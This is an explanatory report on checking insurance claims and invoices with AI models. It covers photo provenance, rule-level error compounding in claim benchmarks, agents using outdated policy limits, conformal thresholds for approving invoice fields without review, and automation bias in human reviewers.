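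| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed capture | A particular app or device recorded the file, and nobody has changed it since | Whether the camera was pointed at real, recent damage or at a picture on a screen |
| Image history | Someone edited the picture, or it appeared in an earlier claim | Whether a picture with no recorded history is genuine |
| Metadata | The date, device and location stored in the file | Whether those details are true, since people can change or remove them |
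| Physical inspection | The car has the damage now, and its shape and height fit the reported accident | Exactly when it happened, and sometimes who caused it |

Some image generators label their pictures as AI-generated. The Decoder reports that images from GPT-4o carry such a label in their metadata, in a format called C2PA. The person checking needs a tool to read the label, and someone may have removed it. Tan and colleagues add that not every commercial generator uses these labels, and that generators people run on their own computers can skip them. A missing label is therefore almost no evidence that a photograph is genuine, although a valid one is good evidence that a generator was involved.

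Documents need a different check, because a forger can copy a logo or invent a reference number. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) recommends confirming the issuer, the document number and the underlying record through a trusted channel. To check a repair invoice, an insurer could look up the garage's phone number instead of using the one on the invoice, then ask whether the garage did the work.

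### Defences that insurers share

An insurer can't tell from its own records whether another insurer has already paid for the dent in a photograph. Insurers could catch photographs reused across companies by comparing image fingerprints, which are codes that stay similar when someone resizes or slightly crops a picture. The hash in a signed file wouldn't work, because any small change to the file produces a completely different hash. Sharing fingerprints would also let insurers look for matches without sending each other every customer's photographs.

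Australian insurers say their defences haven't kept pace with doctored photographs and invented paperwork, and they are working together to combat them (*AI is making fake claims easy. Australia's insurers are fighting back together*, Insurance Business, 2026).

Sharing can also spread a false accusation. If one insurer wrongly marks a driver as a forger and others copy the mark, she could have trouble buying cover anywhere. A shared system would be safer if it recorded the matching photographs and claim dates instead of a verdict. Another insurer could then see that the "reused" picture appeared twice because the driver had reported the same accident to both her own insurer and the other driver's.

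## From single findings to a payout

After an insurer accepts the photographs as genuine, it still has to turn what they show into a payout. That takes many small judgements, such as whether the policy was in force, what caused the damage and whether an exclusion applies. Language models get most of these judgements right, but an average claim needs so many that at least one is usually wrong. The payout is often correct anyway, which makes the error hard to notice.

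### The steps between a claim and its payout

The most detailed evidence comes from *InsClaimBench* (2026), an October test of six language models on car, property and health insurance claims. The inputs were all text, with no images, so the test shows how well models settle a claim when someone has already put the evidence into words.

It divides each claim into four levels:

1. Atomic rules. Each is a statement that the evidence makes true or false, such as "the event falls within the insurance period".
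2. Modules. The rules feed into three broader questions: whether the contract and claimant are eligible, what happened and what caused it, and whether the policy covers the loss.
3. The decision. The insurer pays only if the claim passes all three modules.
4. The amount.

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote 3,780 claim files in 375 families. Each family is one claim plus variants in which selected facts differ. Insurance experts defined the formulas that gave the correct answer at each level.

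In one worked example, someone makes a medical claim for an event during the policy's waiting period, when cover normally hasn't started. The claim passes the waiting-period test because an exception for accidents applies. An exclusion also fits the facts, but it blocks payment only if it is legally valid, has the required connection to the loss and has no exception of its own. This exclusion has an exception, so the insurer owes money.

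The bill is 24,000 yuan. The policy doesn't cover 2,000 of it, and other compensation accounts for 10,000, which leaves 12,000. The policy pays half of the first 10,000 and all of the rest:

payout = 0.5 × 10,000 + 2,000 = 7,000 yuan

A model that overlooks the accident exception would refuse the claim, even if it judged every other rule correctly. If the model instead wrongly decided that the exclusion was unrelated to the loss, the payout would still be 7,000, because the exclusion didn't block payment anyway.

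### How small errors add up

The 3,780 claims contain 86,656 rule judgements, or about 23 each. If a model gets each judgement wrong with probability ε, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets all N right is the standard formula given in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026):

P(all right) = (1 − ε)^N

GPT-5.6-Sol judged 95.48% of the rules correctly, the best result of the six models. For 23 rules, the formula gives 0.9548²³, or about 35%. In the test, the model got every rule right in 36.90% of claims, also the best result. The third column below applies the formula to each model.

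| Model | Single rules right | All rules right, if errors were independent | All rules right | Payout decision right | Decision and amount right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 95.48% | 35% | 36.90% | 80.05% | 69.72% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94.58% | 28% | 31.96% | 79.29% | 73.15% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 91.85% | 14% | 26.43% | 76.64% | 64.88% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.48% | 13% | 15.03% | 74.23% | 47.54% |
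| Kimi K2.6 | 89.31% | 7% | 14.68% | 80.19% | 64.26% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 87.13% | 4% | 26.51% | 77.46% | 69.21% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash got the most individual rules wrong, yet it got every rule right in more claims than Qwen3.5-27B or Kimi K2.6, because many of its errors fell in the same claims. For a given number of errors, this clustering helps an insurer that has people correct the files, since fewer files need correcting. An insurer that compared models only by their accuracy on individual rules would miss this advantage.

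Errors can also be concentrated in one rule. In 44% of property claims, GPT-5.6-Sol misjudged the rule about whether an expense falls under an exclusion. That rule accounts for about 14% of all the model's errors, so a person who checked only that rule would catch a useful share of them.

No model was best on every measure. Kimi K2.6 made the most accurate payout decisions but got every rule right on the fewest claims, and it came fifth once the amount also had to be correct. An error of more than one yuan on a 7,000-yuan payout failed the amount test, while a correct refusal passed automatically because its amount is zero.

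GPT-5.6-Sol both wrote the claims and took the test, which could have favoured it. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the claims instead, no model's accuracy on payout decisions changed by more than 1.09 percentage points for any type of insurance, so the choice of writer seems to matter little.

### A human score that is hard to explain

Four claims experts also judged a sample of about 10% of the families. They got 93.99% of individual rules right, slightly fewer than GPT-5.6-Sol, but they got every rule right in 92.46% of claims, compared with 36.90% for the model. If these figures are accurate, the experts' errors were heavily concentrated in a small share of claims, because independent errors at the same rate would have left only about 24% of claims free of mistakes.

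The two scores imply that the experts' errors were oddly concentrated. The experts got 6.01% of all rules wrong, and all of those errors were in 7.54% of the claims. If those claims had a typical number of rules, the experts got about 80% of the rules in them wrong (6.01 ÷ 7.54), whereas someone answering true or false at random would get only about half wrong.

Averaging doesn't explain the pattern, because *InsClaimBench* calculated each score separately for each expert and then took the mean of the four, which should roughly preserve the relationship between the two scores. The experts also made the right payout decision in 96.79% of claims, so they must have done so in more than half of the claims where they supposedly misjudged most of the rules. An expert might have entered a claim's answers in the wrong rows, or the researchers might have calculated the 92.46% differently from the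 models' figure. The paper gives no explanation, so the gap between 92.46% and 36.90% is poor evidence of how much better people are.

The payout decisions are a better comparison, with 96.79% for the experts and 80.19% for the best model. Even this comparison may favor the experts, because they had the text of the rules and the calculation rules throughout, while the models received the claim file without the atomic rules when they decided whether to pay.

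### Right payouts for wrong reasons

Depending on the model, between 48% and 67% of claims had a correct payout decision but at least one wrong rule judgement. Some of those errors are harmless, like the one about the excluded expense in the medical example. Others may not have affected the payout because the model didn't base its decision on its rule judgements.

The researchers asked about the rules, the modules and the payout in separate requests, without showing the models their earlier answers. The amount was an exception, since a model calculated it only after deciding to pay. The results therefore measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, but can't show whether an early mistake causes later ones.

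GPT-5.6-Sol's payout decisions were only loosely related to its rule judgements. Its decision was right 86% of the time when it had judged every rule correctly, and 76% of the time when it had misjudged at least one. An insurer could remove part of this inconsistency by having ordinary software calculate the decision from the rule judgements, as the experts' formulas do, so that correct judgements always led to a correct decision.

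All six models did worst on the module about events and causes, with an accuracy of 70% to 76%. When GPT-5.6-Sol got this module wrong, its payout decision was also wrong 42% of the time, compared with about 60% for the other two modules. But errors in this module were so common that they occurred in about 425 of its 754 wrong decisions, far more than errors in either of the other modules. In a car claim, this is also the module where photographs would matter most.

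A refusal can be correct for several reasons at once, which makes an incomplete explanation easy to miss. *InsLogicBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested eight older models on written claims under Chinese policies. When a claim both failed a condition for cover and triggered an exclusion, DeepSeek-R1 made the right decision 85% of the time, but its explanations contained only 57% of the points they should have made. It seems to have stopped after finding one reason to refuse. When the only problem was an unmet condition, its accuracy dropped to 71%. In one such case, a policy required vision below 0.02 or a visual field narrower than 5 degrees, and the claimant had 0.03 and 10 degrees. The paper shows one model's answer, which approved the claim.

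A true but incomplete reason may not help a customer fix the problem. Suppose an insurer refuses a driver's claim because she sent no repair invoice, but her policy had also lapsed. Sending the invoice won't get her paid. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) studied this problem in seven rule systems for computer access and US benefits. In six of them, when several rules each blocked a request, knowing one correct reason was almost never enough to get it approved. Asking the model for every blocking rule helped. Checking whether the stated reason was true did little to find bad advice, but a strong model could often spot it when asked whether following the advice would work.

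Checking the reasons with another model is also difficult. In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested text-only decisions based on policies, contracts and regulations. Of the correct decisions, 40.2% lacked complete grounds. In their example, a model rejects a claim because of a missed deadline that the insurer had waived. The rejection is still correct because the policy doesn't cover the loss. The best of 18 existing evaluators ranked a fully justified answer above an incomplete one only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard for completeness is strict, since a valid argument that stops at the first sufficient reason can count as incomplete, but this is reasonable for an insurer that has to explain a refusal.

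### Changing one fact in a claim

*InsClaimBench* includes 3,405 counterfactual pairs, each made up of an original claim and a variant in which the facts behind one rule have changed. The pairs are like the two sets of house photographs that differ only in a family portrait. In the medical example, if the accident were an illness instead, the exception to the waiting period would no longer apply, the module about events and causes would fail, and the payout would drop from 7,000 yuan to zero.

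A model should change the answers that depend on the new fact and leave the others alone. GPT-5.6-Sol judged the changed rules correctly in both versions 84% of the time, but the changed modules only 68% of the time. The other five models showed a similar drop. Across the six models, 29% to 40% of the necessary module updates failed even though the model had judged the original version correctly. *RuleWeaver* (2026), another test of rule-based reasoning, gives examples of the same weakness, with models applying single rules correctly but not carrying a conclusion forward to the next rule.

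In some pairs, a model judged every changed rule correctly in both versions and calculated the original payout correctly. Models still got the new payout wrong in 9% to 19% of these pairs. Sometimes they failed to adjust the amount, and sometimes they changed an amount that should have stayed the same.

Models also misjudged modules while getting the payout right. In some pairs, the correct answer to a module changed but the correct payout did not. Even when a model got both payouts right, it misjudged a changed module in 27% to 68% of these pairs. The sample is small, with 111 to 147 pairs per model.

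All of these hidden errors should occur in refused claims. A claim has to pass every module to be payable, so the version that fails the changed module must have a payout of zero. If both versions have the same payout, both are therefore refused. An insurer that checks only the amounts would find nothing wrong with these files, but the customer might receive a letter that gives the wrong reason for the refusal.

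### How a false image finding could enter

*InsClaimBench* had no photographs, and the tests of damage recognition stopped before the payout, so the effect of a false damage finding on a payout can only be inferred. In a design like that of *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling*, the false finding would enter at the first step, before the insurer's own calculations.

Take the driver who scraped a pillar and should receive $1,440. Suppose the vision model mistakes a brownish reflection beside the scrape for rust. The written finding says "rusted scratch, probably old". The next steps could then go wrong in turn:

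1. The rule "the damage existed before the accident" becomes true.
2. The claim fails the module about events and causes.
3. The insurer refuses to pay, and the driver gets nothing.

Each step after the first is reasonable given the finding, so a language model that checked the reasoning without the photograph would rate it as sound.

One false finding could also affect several rules. A false finding of "rusted" might lead the model to conclude that the driver's account doesn't match the damage, and then that she was dishonest. These errors would not be independent, so the compounding formula wouldn't apply. Because they would all favor refusal, it could look better supported than it is.

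*Commonsense Reasoning in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey, warns that in most current systems each part treats the output of earlier parts as correct, and that uncertainty about an image doesn't reach the parts that reason about it. An insurer could pass the vision model's uncertainty along with the finding, such as "rust or reflection". It could also run the chain twice, once with the rust and once without. If the payout changes from $1,440 to zero, someone should look at the photograph before the insurer refuses the claim. If the payout stays the same, the finding doesn't need an urgent check.

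### Approving claims after the policy has changed

Even a correct finding can be out of date by the time the insurer pays. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, tested this in September with agents, which are models that operate software by themselves. Each agent worked as a claims adjuster at an invented health insurer and received both the text and a screenshot of every page it opened. It had to approve one claim for the correct amount:

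approved amount = the smaller of (claimed amount − deductible) and the current policy limit

After the agent had seen the policy page, the limit changed without warning when it opened the approval form. The old page was still available to revisit, and now showed the new limit. These are three of the ten claims:

| Claimed amount minus deductible | Old limit | New limit | Correct approval | Approval with the old limit |
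|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,931.22 | 1,400 | 3,575 | 3,575 | 1,400 |
| 2,694.51 | 1,550 | 3,050 | 2,694.51 | 1,550 |
| 2,054.58 | 1,925 | 725 | 725 | 1,925 |

An agent that used the old limit would underpay the first claim by 2,175 and overpay the third by 1,200. On the second claim, an agent that noticed the change and just copied the new limit would also be wrong.

Claude Opus 5 approved all ten claims correctly. It reopened the policy page every time, perhaps because the instructions referred to the limit "as it stands when you approve". Claude Sonnet 5 had the same instructions but reopened the page only once, and used the old limit in nine of the ten claims. Gemini 3.1 Pro got none right, because it used the old limit in nine and never finished the tenth.

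Kadu and colleagues then repeated the test with the current policy displayed again just before approval. Sonnet 5 got nine claims right and Gemini got five. On its other five claims, Gemini ran out of its 40 permitted actions before approving anything, so it made no wrong payments. In this test, neither model approved a claim using the old limit.

Ten claims per model is a small sample. Sonnet 5's improvement was statistically significant, but not after Kadu and colleagues corrected for all the tests in their paper. Gemini's improvement fell just short of significance even without the correction. The agents also received screenshots in different ways, so the scores can't be used to rank the models. Because the limit appeared in the page text, the test doesn't show whether an agent could have read it from the screenshot. The researchers had planned a screenshot-only version but stopped it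 before running any model, because some pages didn't fit on the screen and a few numbers were illegible.

A reminder to check may be much less effective than showing the new value. In a separate task, booking clinic appointments, a session's location changed after the agent had seen it. Opus 5 succeeded in none of 16 cases without help, in 2 with a reminder and a link to the current record, and in 15 when the new location was on the screen. So although Opus 5 had rechecked every insurance policy, it rarely rechecked the clinic's records, even when given a link.

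An insurer's software can check an insurance payment without relying on the agent to notice an error. At the moment of approval, it can read the current limit, recalculate the amount and block the payment if the result differs from the proposed amount. A cap on automatic approvals would limit the loss from any error this check misses.

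## Approving invoice fields without human review: a bank's method

Software that recalculates a payment still depends on the figures it starts from, which a VLM may have read from an invoice. A bank can have clerks check every value, or it can accept the values that are probably right without human review, which banks call straight-through processing, and send only the rest to a clerk.

*Perception, Layout, and Validation* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method from the Singapore bank OCBC for approving invoice fields without human review. When up to 10% of the approved values were allowed to be wrong, an error rate few banks would accept, the method approved 49% to 72% of fields. Using the VLMs' own stated confidence under the same limit, only 0.1% to 7.0% could be approved.

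The researchers tested public documents, so the results may not carry over to OCBC's own paperwork. The DocILE collection contains real invoices, FATURA contains computer-generated ones, and VRDU contains advertising order forms. Two VLMs, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, read the fields, and only 52% to 64% of their values were correct. In ExtractBench, VLMs scored above 95% on ordinary invoices. Strict marking probably explains part of the gap, because the researchers required names and addresses to match the reference exactly, apart from accents, capitals and punctuation.

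### Confident answers and repeated answers

Each VLM was prompted to rate its confidence in every value from 0 to 100. To be useful, this rating has to be higher for correct values than for wrong ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct value is rated above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74, depending on the model and the documents.

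In one example, Gemini gave a form's issue date as 08/06/2020 with 99.5% confidence. The form was issued on 07/21/2020. Gemini had returned the print date from the page's footer, although both dates were clearly legible.

Jin and colleagues queried each model five times and used the share of matching answers as a confidence score. This score's AUROC was 0.54 to 0.73, lower than that of the model's stated confidence in four of six comparisons, although it took five times as many queries.

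Suppose the garage's invoice has a subtotal of $1,600, tax of $240 and a total of $1,840. If the 8 is smudged, the model might answer $1,840 four times and $1,340 once, and the disagreement is a useful warning. If the model mistakes the subtotal for the total, it may answer $1,600 all five times. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls this a self-consistent error. Such errors can be common on hard questions. In Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), models answered difficult science questions 50 times each. In one set of results, agreement was high in 77% of cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those.

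Kumar (2026) points out in *Beyond Logprobs* that five answers also make a coarse score, with only six possible confidence values. The strictest rule is to approve a field only when all five answers match. If more than 10% of those fields are wrong, the bank has no stricter rule to try. That would explain why Jin and colleagues could approve at most 0.4% of fields at the 10% target when they used agreement.

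Changing the picture slightly between readings works better than repeating the same question. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, had small models read each short piece of text five times, with small shifts, crops and changes of scale, and released an answer only if enough readings agreed. For LLaVA-Phi3 on one set of images, extreme errors such as long runs of invented text fell from 3.37% of answers to 0.03% of released ones. But about 23% of the released answers still contained some mistake. The method also might not catch a model that reports a clearly printed subtotal instead of the total, because the subtotal would look the same in every version.

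### One total, three checks

OCBC's method adds evidence from outside the VLM. As in Fullerton's system, character recognition software locates the text on the page, and a program then searches that text for the VLM's value. If the VLM returns $1,340 and the program can't find that number in the text, the value is probably wrong. The program then calculates 34 features of each value, in three groups.

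The first check is legibility. Software measures the sharpness, contrast and height of the characters, compares the VLM's value with the recognised text, and counts characters that are easy to confuse, such as 5 and S. The check uses 11 features in all, including the VLM's stated confidence. A smudged $1,840 would score poorly on sharpness, and the VLM's value would probably differ from the recognised text. A clearly printed subtotal would pass easily.

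The second check is position. Software finds the nearest word that looks like a label, preferably to the left on the same line, and measures how far away the value is:

z = (centre of value − centre of label) ÷ height of label

The method measures the distance from a label to an amount in label heights, so the result is the same on a small scan and a large one. If the word "Total" is 3 mm tall and its centre is 60 mm to the left of the amount's centre, the amount is 20 label heights away. The method then finds the 50 earlier documents with the most similar arrangement of text and uses them to estimate how likely the field is to be in that position. If no earlier documents are similar, it uses the field's usual position across all documents.

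This check caught Gemini's footer date. The combined score for that value was 0.083, against 0.943 for the correct date, which Qwen had found.

The method may help less with the garage's subtotal. The software chooses a label by its position, regardless of its meaning, so the amounts beside "Subtotal" and "Total" can be almost the same distance from their labels. The method also records how far down the page each value is, which could separate the two, but a long list of parts moves both down.

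The third check is validity, where software tests whether a date is possible, an account number has the right check digits, and net + tax = gross. On the garage's invoice, $1,600 + $240 = $1,840, so a total of $1,600 is $240 too low. The last feature records whether a second VLM returned the same value. If they disagree, the method scores both values and keeps the higher-scoring one.

The sum check can also miss errors. If a model misreads the subtotal as $1,100 and the total as $1,340, the figures still add up. The prompt also stated that gross equals net plus tax, so a model could make an unclear figure fit the others. The rules added little in these tests, which Jin and colleagues attribute to wrong values in a valid format and to the lack of account numbers with check digits. Position features accounted for 49% of the influence on the combined score, legibility for 39%, and validity for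 12%. The validity share came largely from the second VLM.

A second VLM is useful, but it often shares the first one's errors, as in the forgery tests. When two language models both answered a question wrong on a set of standard tests, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). Shared errors matter for designs like the one in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), in which Răduță, Velicu and colleagues at the software vendor FlowX.AI multiply the miss rates of successive checks. Two checks that each miss 5% of errors would together miss 0.25% if their misses were independent, but 3% if the second check misses 60% of the errors that got past the first.

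### Turning a score into an approval threshold

LightGBM, the type of model that predicted house prices in the Australian test, combines the 34 features into one score, the estimated probability that the value is right. The bank then approves every value above some threshold. Three choices determine what it can guarantee about those values:

- The target error, α, is the largest acceptable share of wrong values among the approved ones.
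- The calibration set is a collection of documents with known correct values that played no part in training the score.
- The confidence of the guarantee is 1 − δ. With δ = 10%, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of drawing an unlucky calibration set and choosing a threshold that misses the target.

Jin and colleagues use a procedure from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, which belongs to a family of methods called conformal risk control. It treats every threshold as unsafe until the calibration set provides strong evidence that it is safe. Suppose a threshold approves n calibration fields and k of them are wrong. The bank finds the highest true error rate r that could plausibly have produced so few errors:

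P(k or fewer errors in n fields, if the true rate is r) = δ

The threshold passes if r is no higher than α. In the version described in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), the bank starts with the strictest threshold, then tries looser ones until one fails. If it instead tried many thresholds and chose the one it preferred from those that passed, that threshold might have passed by luck. Choosing this way approves more fields, but *Look Again Before You Abstain* (2026) classes the result as uncertified.

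This invented example has 1,000 calibration fields and δ = 10%.

| Approve scores of at least | Fields approved | Wrong | Observed error | Highest plausible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 120 | 1 | 0.8% | 3.2% |
| 0.95 | 200 | 6 | 3.0% | 5.2% |
| 0.85 | 400 | 24 | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.75 | 500 | 40 | 8.0% | 9.8% |
| 0.65 | 600 | 57 | 9.5% | 11.2% |

With a 10% error target, the bank would use a threshold of 0.75 and approve half the fields. The 0.65 threshold fails even though its observed error is below 10%, because the true rate could plausibly be 11.2%. With a 5% target, the bank would use 0.98 and approve only 12% of fields. On the garage's invoice, a date with a score of 0.80 would pass at the 10% target but not at 5%, and a total of $1,600 with a score of 0.22 would go to a clerk either way.

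Stricter targets need much larger calibration sets. Even if none of the approved values is wrong, a threshold has to approve 22 calibration fields to pass at 10%, 230 to pass at 1%, and about 2,300 to pass at 0.1%.

Jin and colleagues report neither δ nor the size of their calibration sets, so readers can't tell from the paper how strong the guarantee is. They do report that the observed error stayed at or below each target.

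### Approval rates at 5% and 10%

The combined score had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.997. The table shows the share of fields approved at each error target. The ranges cover the two VLMs, and the full method uses both.

| Documents | Stated confidence, 5% | Stated confidence, 10% | Full method, 5% | Full method, 10% | Full method, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–1.6% | 28.1% | 49.4% | 66.5% |
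| Generated invoices | 0.1–1.4% | 0.1–7.0% | 68.4% | 72.3% | 81.6% |
| Advertising forms | 0.1–1.5% | 0.1–2.9% | 41.3% | 70.8% | 83.8% |

Halving the error target on real invoices cuts the share of fields approved without review from 49.4% to 28.1%, so clerks have to check nearly three quarters of the fields. With only one VLM, approvals at a 5% error target drop to about 21%. Approvals on the generated invoices fall very little, but those invoices come from clean templates, so the real invoices are a better guide to what a bank could expect.

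On the generated invoices, Gemini's reading errors were the main limit on how many values the method could approve. Gemini got 63.9% of the fields right. If 10% of approved values may be wrong, then even with a perfect score, the method could approve at most 63.9 ÷ 0.9 = 71% of Gemini's values. The method without the second VLM approved 70.5%, so a VLM that made fewer mistakes would help more on these invoices than a better score.

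Kumar's similar system used GPT-4o on DocILE and reached an AUROC of 0.928, compared with 0.692 for stated confidence and 0.744 for agreement among five answers. But one of its main results is impossible as stated. The paper reports 99.1% accuracy when the system approves 80% of fields, yet only 73.3% of the test values were correct. Even a perfect score would have to approve some wrong values to reach 80%, so its accuracy couldn't exceed 73.3 ÷ 80 = 91.6%. (The abstract gives the 99.1% for the highest confidence band, which is possible.)

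### One wrong value in ten

At a 10% target, 1,000 automatically approved invoice totals could include 100 wrong ones. An invoice with several approved fields is more likely to contain an error than any single field is. The real invoices had about ten scored fields each, so the method approved about five per invoice at this target. If 10% of approved values are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong value among five is 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%. At the 5% target, with about three approved fields, it is 1 − 0.95³ = 14%. Errors probably cluster on bad scans, which would lower both figures.

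Approving half the fields frees fewer than half the invoices from review, because every field a payment needs must be approved. Suppose a payment needs five fields, including the payee and the total, and each has a 49.4% chance of approval. If the approvals are independent, all five are approved on 3% of invoices. The real share should be higher, because clear invoices in a familiar layout would tend to have most of their fields approved, but Jin and colleagues report only the rate for single fields.

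The guarantee also depends on what counts as an error. Qwen returned "Cumulus-Lake Charles KYKZ-FM" as a vendor's name, which was marked wrong because the reference leaves out the radio station's call sign, though a clerk might not care about the difference. The rule for dates is much too generous, since two dates match if they share at least two components. 21 July 2020 therefore matches 25 July 2020, so a wrong payment deadline could count as correct. The rules also cover only values that a model returned, so a missing tax amount doesn't count as an error.

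A bank could set a stricter error target for the payee and the total than for a vendor's email address. Jin and colleagues apply the guarantee separately to each type of field, so a low error rate on email addresses can't offset a high one on totals. But an invoice has only one total, so a 0.1% target would require at least 2,300 calibration invoices whose totals were approved, with no errors among those totals. The researchers had 500 real invoices for their whole evaluation.

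### Errors that share a page

The calculation in the threshold table assumes that errors in different fields are independent, but one crumpled page can cause errors in every field on it. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, measured this effect on 800 receipts. Claude Sonnet 5 had extracted 13,859 values from text produced by character recognition software, rather than from the images, and 49% of the values were correct. Because errors clustered on the same receipts, the calibration set provided only about half as much evidence as its size suggested.

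The table shows how much Gurram could approve at a 10% target under increasingly strict guarantees. The first row also uses a more flexible score than the others.

| Guarantee | Fields approved | Observed error |
|---|---|---|
| Meets the target on average | 31.8% | 9.6% |
| 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% |
| 90% confidence, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| 90% confidence, if only whole receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% |

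The first method missed the target in 47.5% of random splits of the data. Only the last method's assumption fits real receipts, but that method often approved nothing. At a 5% target, the guarantee in the second row allowed only 4.7% of fields to be approved without review.

Gurram also found that training a flexible score and choosing its threshold on the same fields makes results look much better than they are. In a smaller batch, a system set up this way approved 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of the approved values were wrong.

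Jin and colleagues kept each document's fields together when they split their data, but they describe no correction for clustering, so their guarantee is probably weaker than it looks. The true error could still be lower than the reported one. Three people rechecked 149 values that Gurram's first method had approved and found only two wrong. The automatic marking had counted some correct values as errors.

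### Documents unlike the calibration set

Even a sound guarantee applies only while new documents resemble the calibration set. A new supplier, a different scanner or an update to the VLM can change the error rate while the threshold stays the same. The guarantee also holds only on average. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) points out that methods of this kind don't show that any particular answer is reliable.

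Jin and colleagues reply that banks mostly see the same forms, and that an unfamiliar layout gets less support from the position check, which lowers the field's score and sends it to a clerk. This design is sensible, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that the score will fall far enough. Their stronger safeguard is to recalibrate the threshold using the sample of approved values that staff already check. The bank could also give recent documents more weight, although the threshold would then be based on less evidence.

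A forger could exploit the preference for familiar layouts by copying a regular supplier's template and changing only the bank account. The fake invoice would be legible, have every value in its usual place and add up correctly. Two VLMs would also agree on the account number, so the bank still needs a separate check for forgery.

### Looking for doubt inside the model

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, looked for signs of error inside the VLM. They recorded the internal numbers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B while the models answered questions about text in images and videos. They then trained a small classifier, or probe, on each layer to predict whether the answer was right. A vote among the probes from the five best layers determined whether to release the answer or abstain.

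The researchers counted a decision as correct if it released a right answer or withheld a wrong one. Across four sets of questions, the probes made the correct decision for Qwen 75.0% of the time, compared with 64.6% for agreement among five answers and 60.4% for stated confidence. For Gemma, the probes beat agreement by only about one percentage point. The signal was often strongest in the middle layers, as it was for the leg counts in altered pictures.

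Probes need only one run of the model and no archive of old invoices, but they need labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which a bank doesn't get when it uses Gemini through Google's service. They can also fail on unfamiliar material. Qwen probes trained on charts, maps and web pages made the correct decision 53.7% of the time on the other three sets, compared with 68.0% for agreement. Probes trained on a more varied set did better than agreement, with 66.8% correct compared with 63.1%.

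The probes also set no limit on the error rate. On the most varied set, about 22% of the Qwen answers they released were wrong, slightly above OCBC's loosest error target of 20%, although the tasks were different.

A probe might well detect that a smudged 8 was hard to read. It seems less likely to catch a subtotal that the model read clearly but returned as the total. Checking the sum or using a second VLM could expose that error. A bank that runs an open model could use both methods by adding the probe's output to the other 34 features and recalibrating the threshold.

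*IntroConformal* (2026) already combines a VLM's internal signals with a formal error limit, and its tests include documents. It tested each threshold at 10% but guaranteed an error limit of 17%. A bank that buys such a system should ask the supplier which of the two numbers it is quoting.

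## What human reviewers catch and miss

When a bank or insurer doesn't approve a file automatically, a person reviews it, usually with the model's answer attached. Reviewers catch many of the model's mistakes, but they also tend to accept a machine's suggestion when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias. The size of the effect varies widely between experiments, depending on the reviewer's experience, the kind of mistake and how the software presents its advice.

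### What a reviewer needs to overrule a model

A driver's insurance claim can fail because a vision model mistakes a reflection for rust. An adjuster who looks at the photographs before reading the model's summary sees a fresh scrape with a brownish reflection beside it, so she has a reason to disagree when she reads "rusted scratch, probably old". An adjuster who receives only the summary can see that the refusal follows from the finding, but not that the finding is wrong.

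Effective oversight requires more than seeing the photographs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists conditions for it, which translate into five things the adjuster needs.

| What she needs | How the review fails without it |
|---|---|
| The original evidence | She can't see that the "rust" is a reflection |
| Time | She has 40 more files to close today and only glances at the picture |
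| Competence | She doesn't know what a fresh scrape looks like |
| Authority | Only her manager can reverse a refusal |
| A reason to disagree | Everything in the file repeats the model's finding |

For figures taken from documents, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) recommends giving the reviewer the predicted value, the exact text on the page, its location, the model's confidence and the result of any consistency check. The reviewer should also be able to open the source image and reject the model's reading.

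### Checking figures against a document

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers wrote the figures themselves but presented them as the work of an AI. The workers' success depended heavily on the type of error.

| Error in the suggested figure | Share caught |
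|---|---|
| Misread digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong row or column | About 77% |
| A figure that broke the rules for what to count | 31% |

A model reading a repair estimate can misread $1,840 as $1,340, report the subtotal instead of the total, or accept a charge that it read correctly but that the policy doesn't cover. A reviewer can find the first two errors by looking at the page, but she has to know the policy to find the third.

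Half the participants had to type in the right value whenever they rejected a suggestion. They rejected fewer suggestions than the other half, so they let more errors through but also changed fewer correct figures, and the two groups' overall accuracy hardly differed. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. The chance of a bonus made no clear difference. Everyone saw a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how well people would have read the tables without one.

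In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students review debt cases averaging about 55 pages, some of them scanned. Half of the reviews were unaided, and half came with recommendations from a system built on GPT-4.1, each linked to a quote or table in the court file. With the system, students' accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher on average across the legal requirements, and they took 26% less time. Accuracy on the date of the last payment rose from 78% to 88%, while the system alone scored 87%.

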